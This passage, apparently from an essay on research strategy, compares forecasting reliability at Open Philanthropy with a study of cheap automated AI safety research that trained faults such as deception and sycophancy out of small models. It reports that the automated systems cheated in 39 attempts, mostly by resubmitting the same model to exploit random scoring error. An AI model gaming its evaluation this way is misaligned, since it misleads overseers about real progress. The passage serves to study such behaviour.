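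Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their grants and later marked true or false. Events usually happened about as often as the staff had predicted. The exception was events they thought more than 90 per cent likely, of which only slightly more than half happened, but there were just eight of these. The average squared error was 0.217, where 0 is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. So the staff's probabilities were fairly reliable overall, but the staff were not very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not.

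The staff usually scored their own forecasts, and many were about near-term milestones, such as whether a group would hire people on time. A funder could predict such milestones well and still greatly overestimate the chance of a rare, enormous success. Forecasts work better for judging a single trial, where the team can say beforehand what result it expects and how likely that is.

### When a failed attempt costs a few dollars

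In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described AI systems that carried out some safety research themselves, at very low cost. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The systems, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five systems worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

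1. The system reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it cannot change once it has seen the result.
3. Another AI system checks the code for rule-breaking.
4. The system trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on several tests, and the result goes on a forum that all five systems can read.

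The systems tried 1,601 methods in all, and the researchers kept the best one for each fault. Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flawed measures of success.

Each system cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost at most $960 over 48 hours. If they tried 160 methods in that time, each attempt cost about $6, not counting the computing needed to train and test the models. Human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours to develop an idea, so each cost up to $1,200.

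When each attempt costs $6, a search can be a good bet even if almost every attempt fails and nobody learns anything from the failures. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 150 attempts cost $900 and have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Even the weak trial of A, worth about 7, would be a good bet if it cost 1.

Sharing results may still have helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from the search for a sycophancy method, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. They ran each version only once, and the forum held successes as well as failures, so this is weak evidence that the systems learned from the failures. But the systems routinely described every method, which removes one of the main reasons people give for not reporting null results.

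Hundreds of cheap failures can also test only a narrow range of approaches. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic kind of training, which dominated the earlier literature. If they had all failed, that would have been good evidence against this kind of training but very little evidence against the alternatives.

Keeping the best of many attempts also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and random error typically moves each score by about three points. The highest score will then be about eight points too high. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, and in 26 of those a system had resubmitted the same model, hoping that random error would raise its score.

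To guard against this, Chen and colleagues also used tests that the systems had never seen. On those tests, the top-scoring method for each of the ten faults still did better than no training, so luck cannot explain all of the improvement. The best methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers had worked on. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

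The attempts were quick because good tests already existed and training took half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults may have no tests, and that some may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. Researchers searching for such a fault might first have to spend months designing a test, and scoring each attempt could take several long runs. They could then make only a few attempts, and each would again need a high detection probability for its failure to be worth much.
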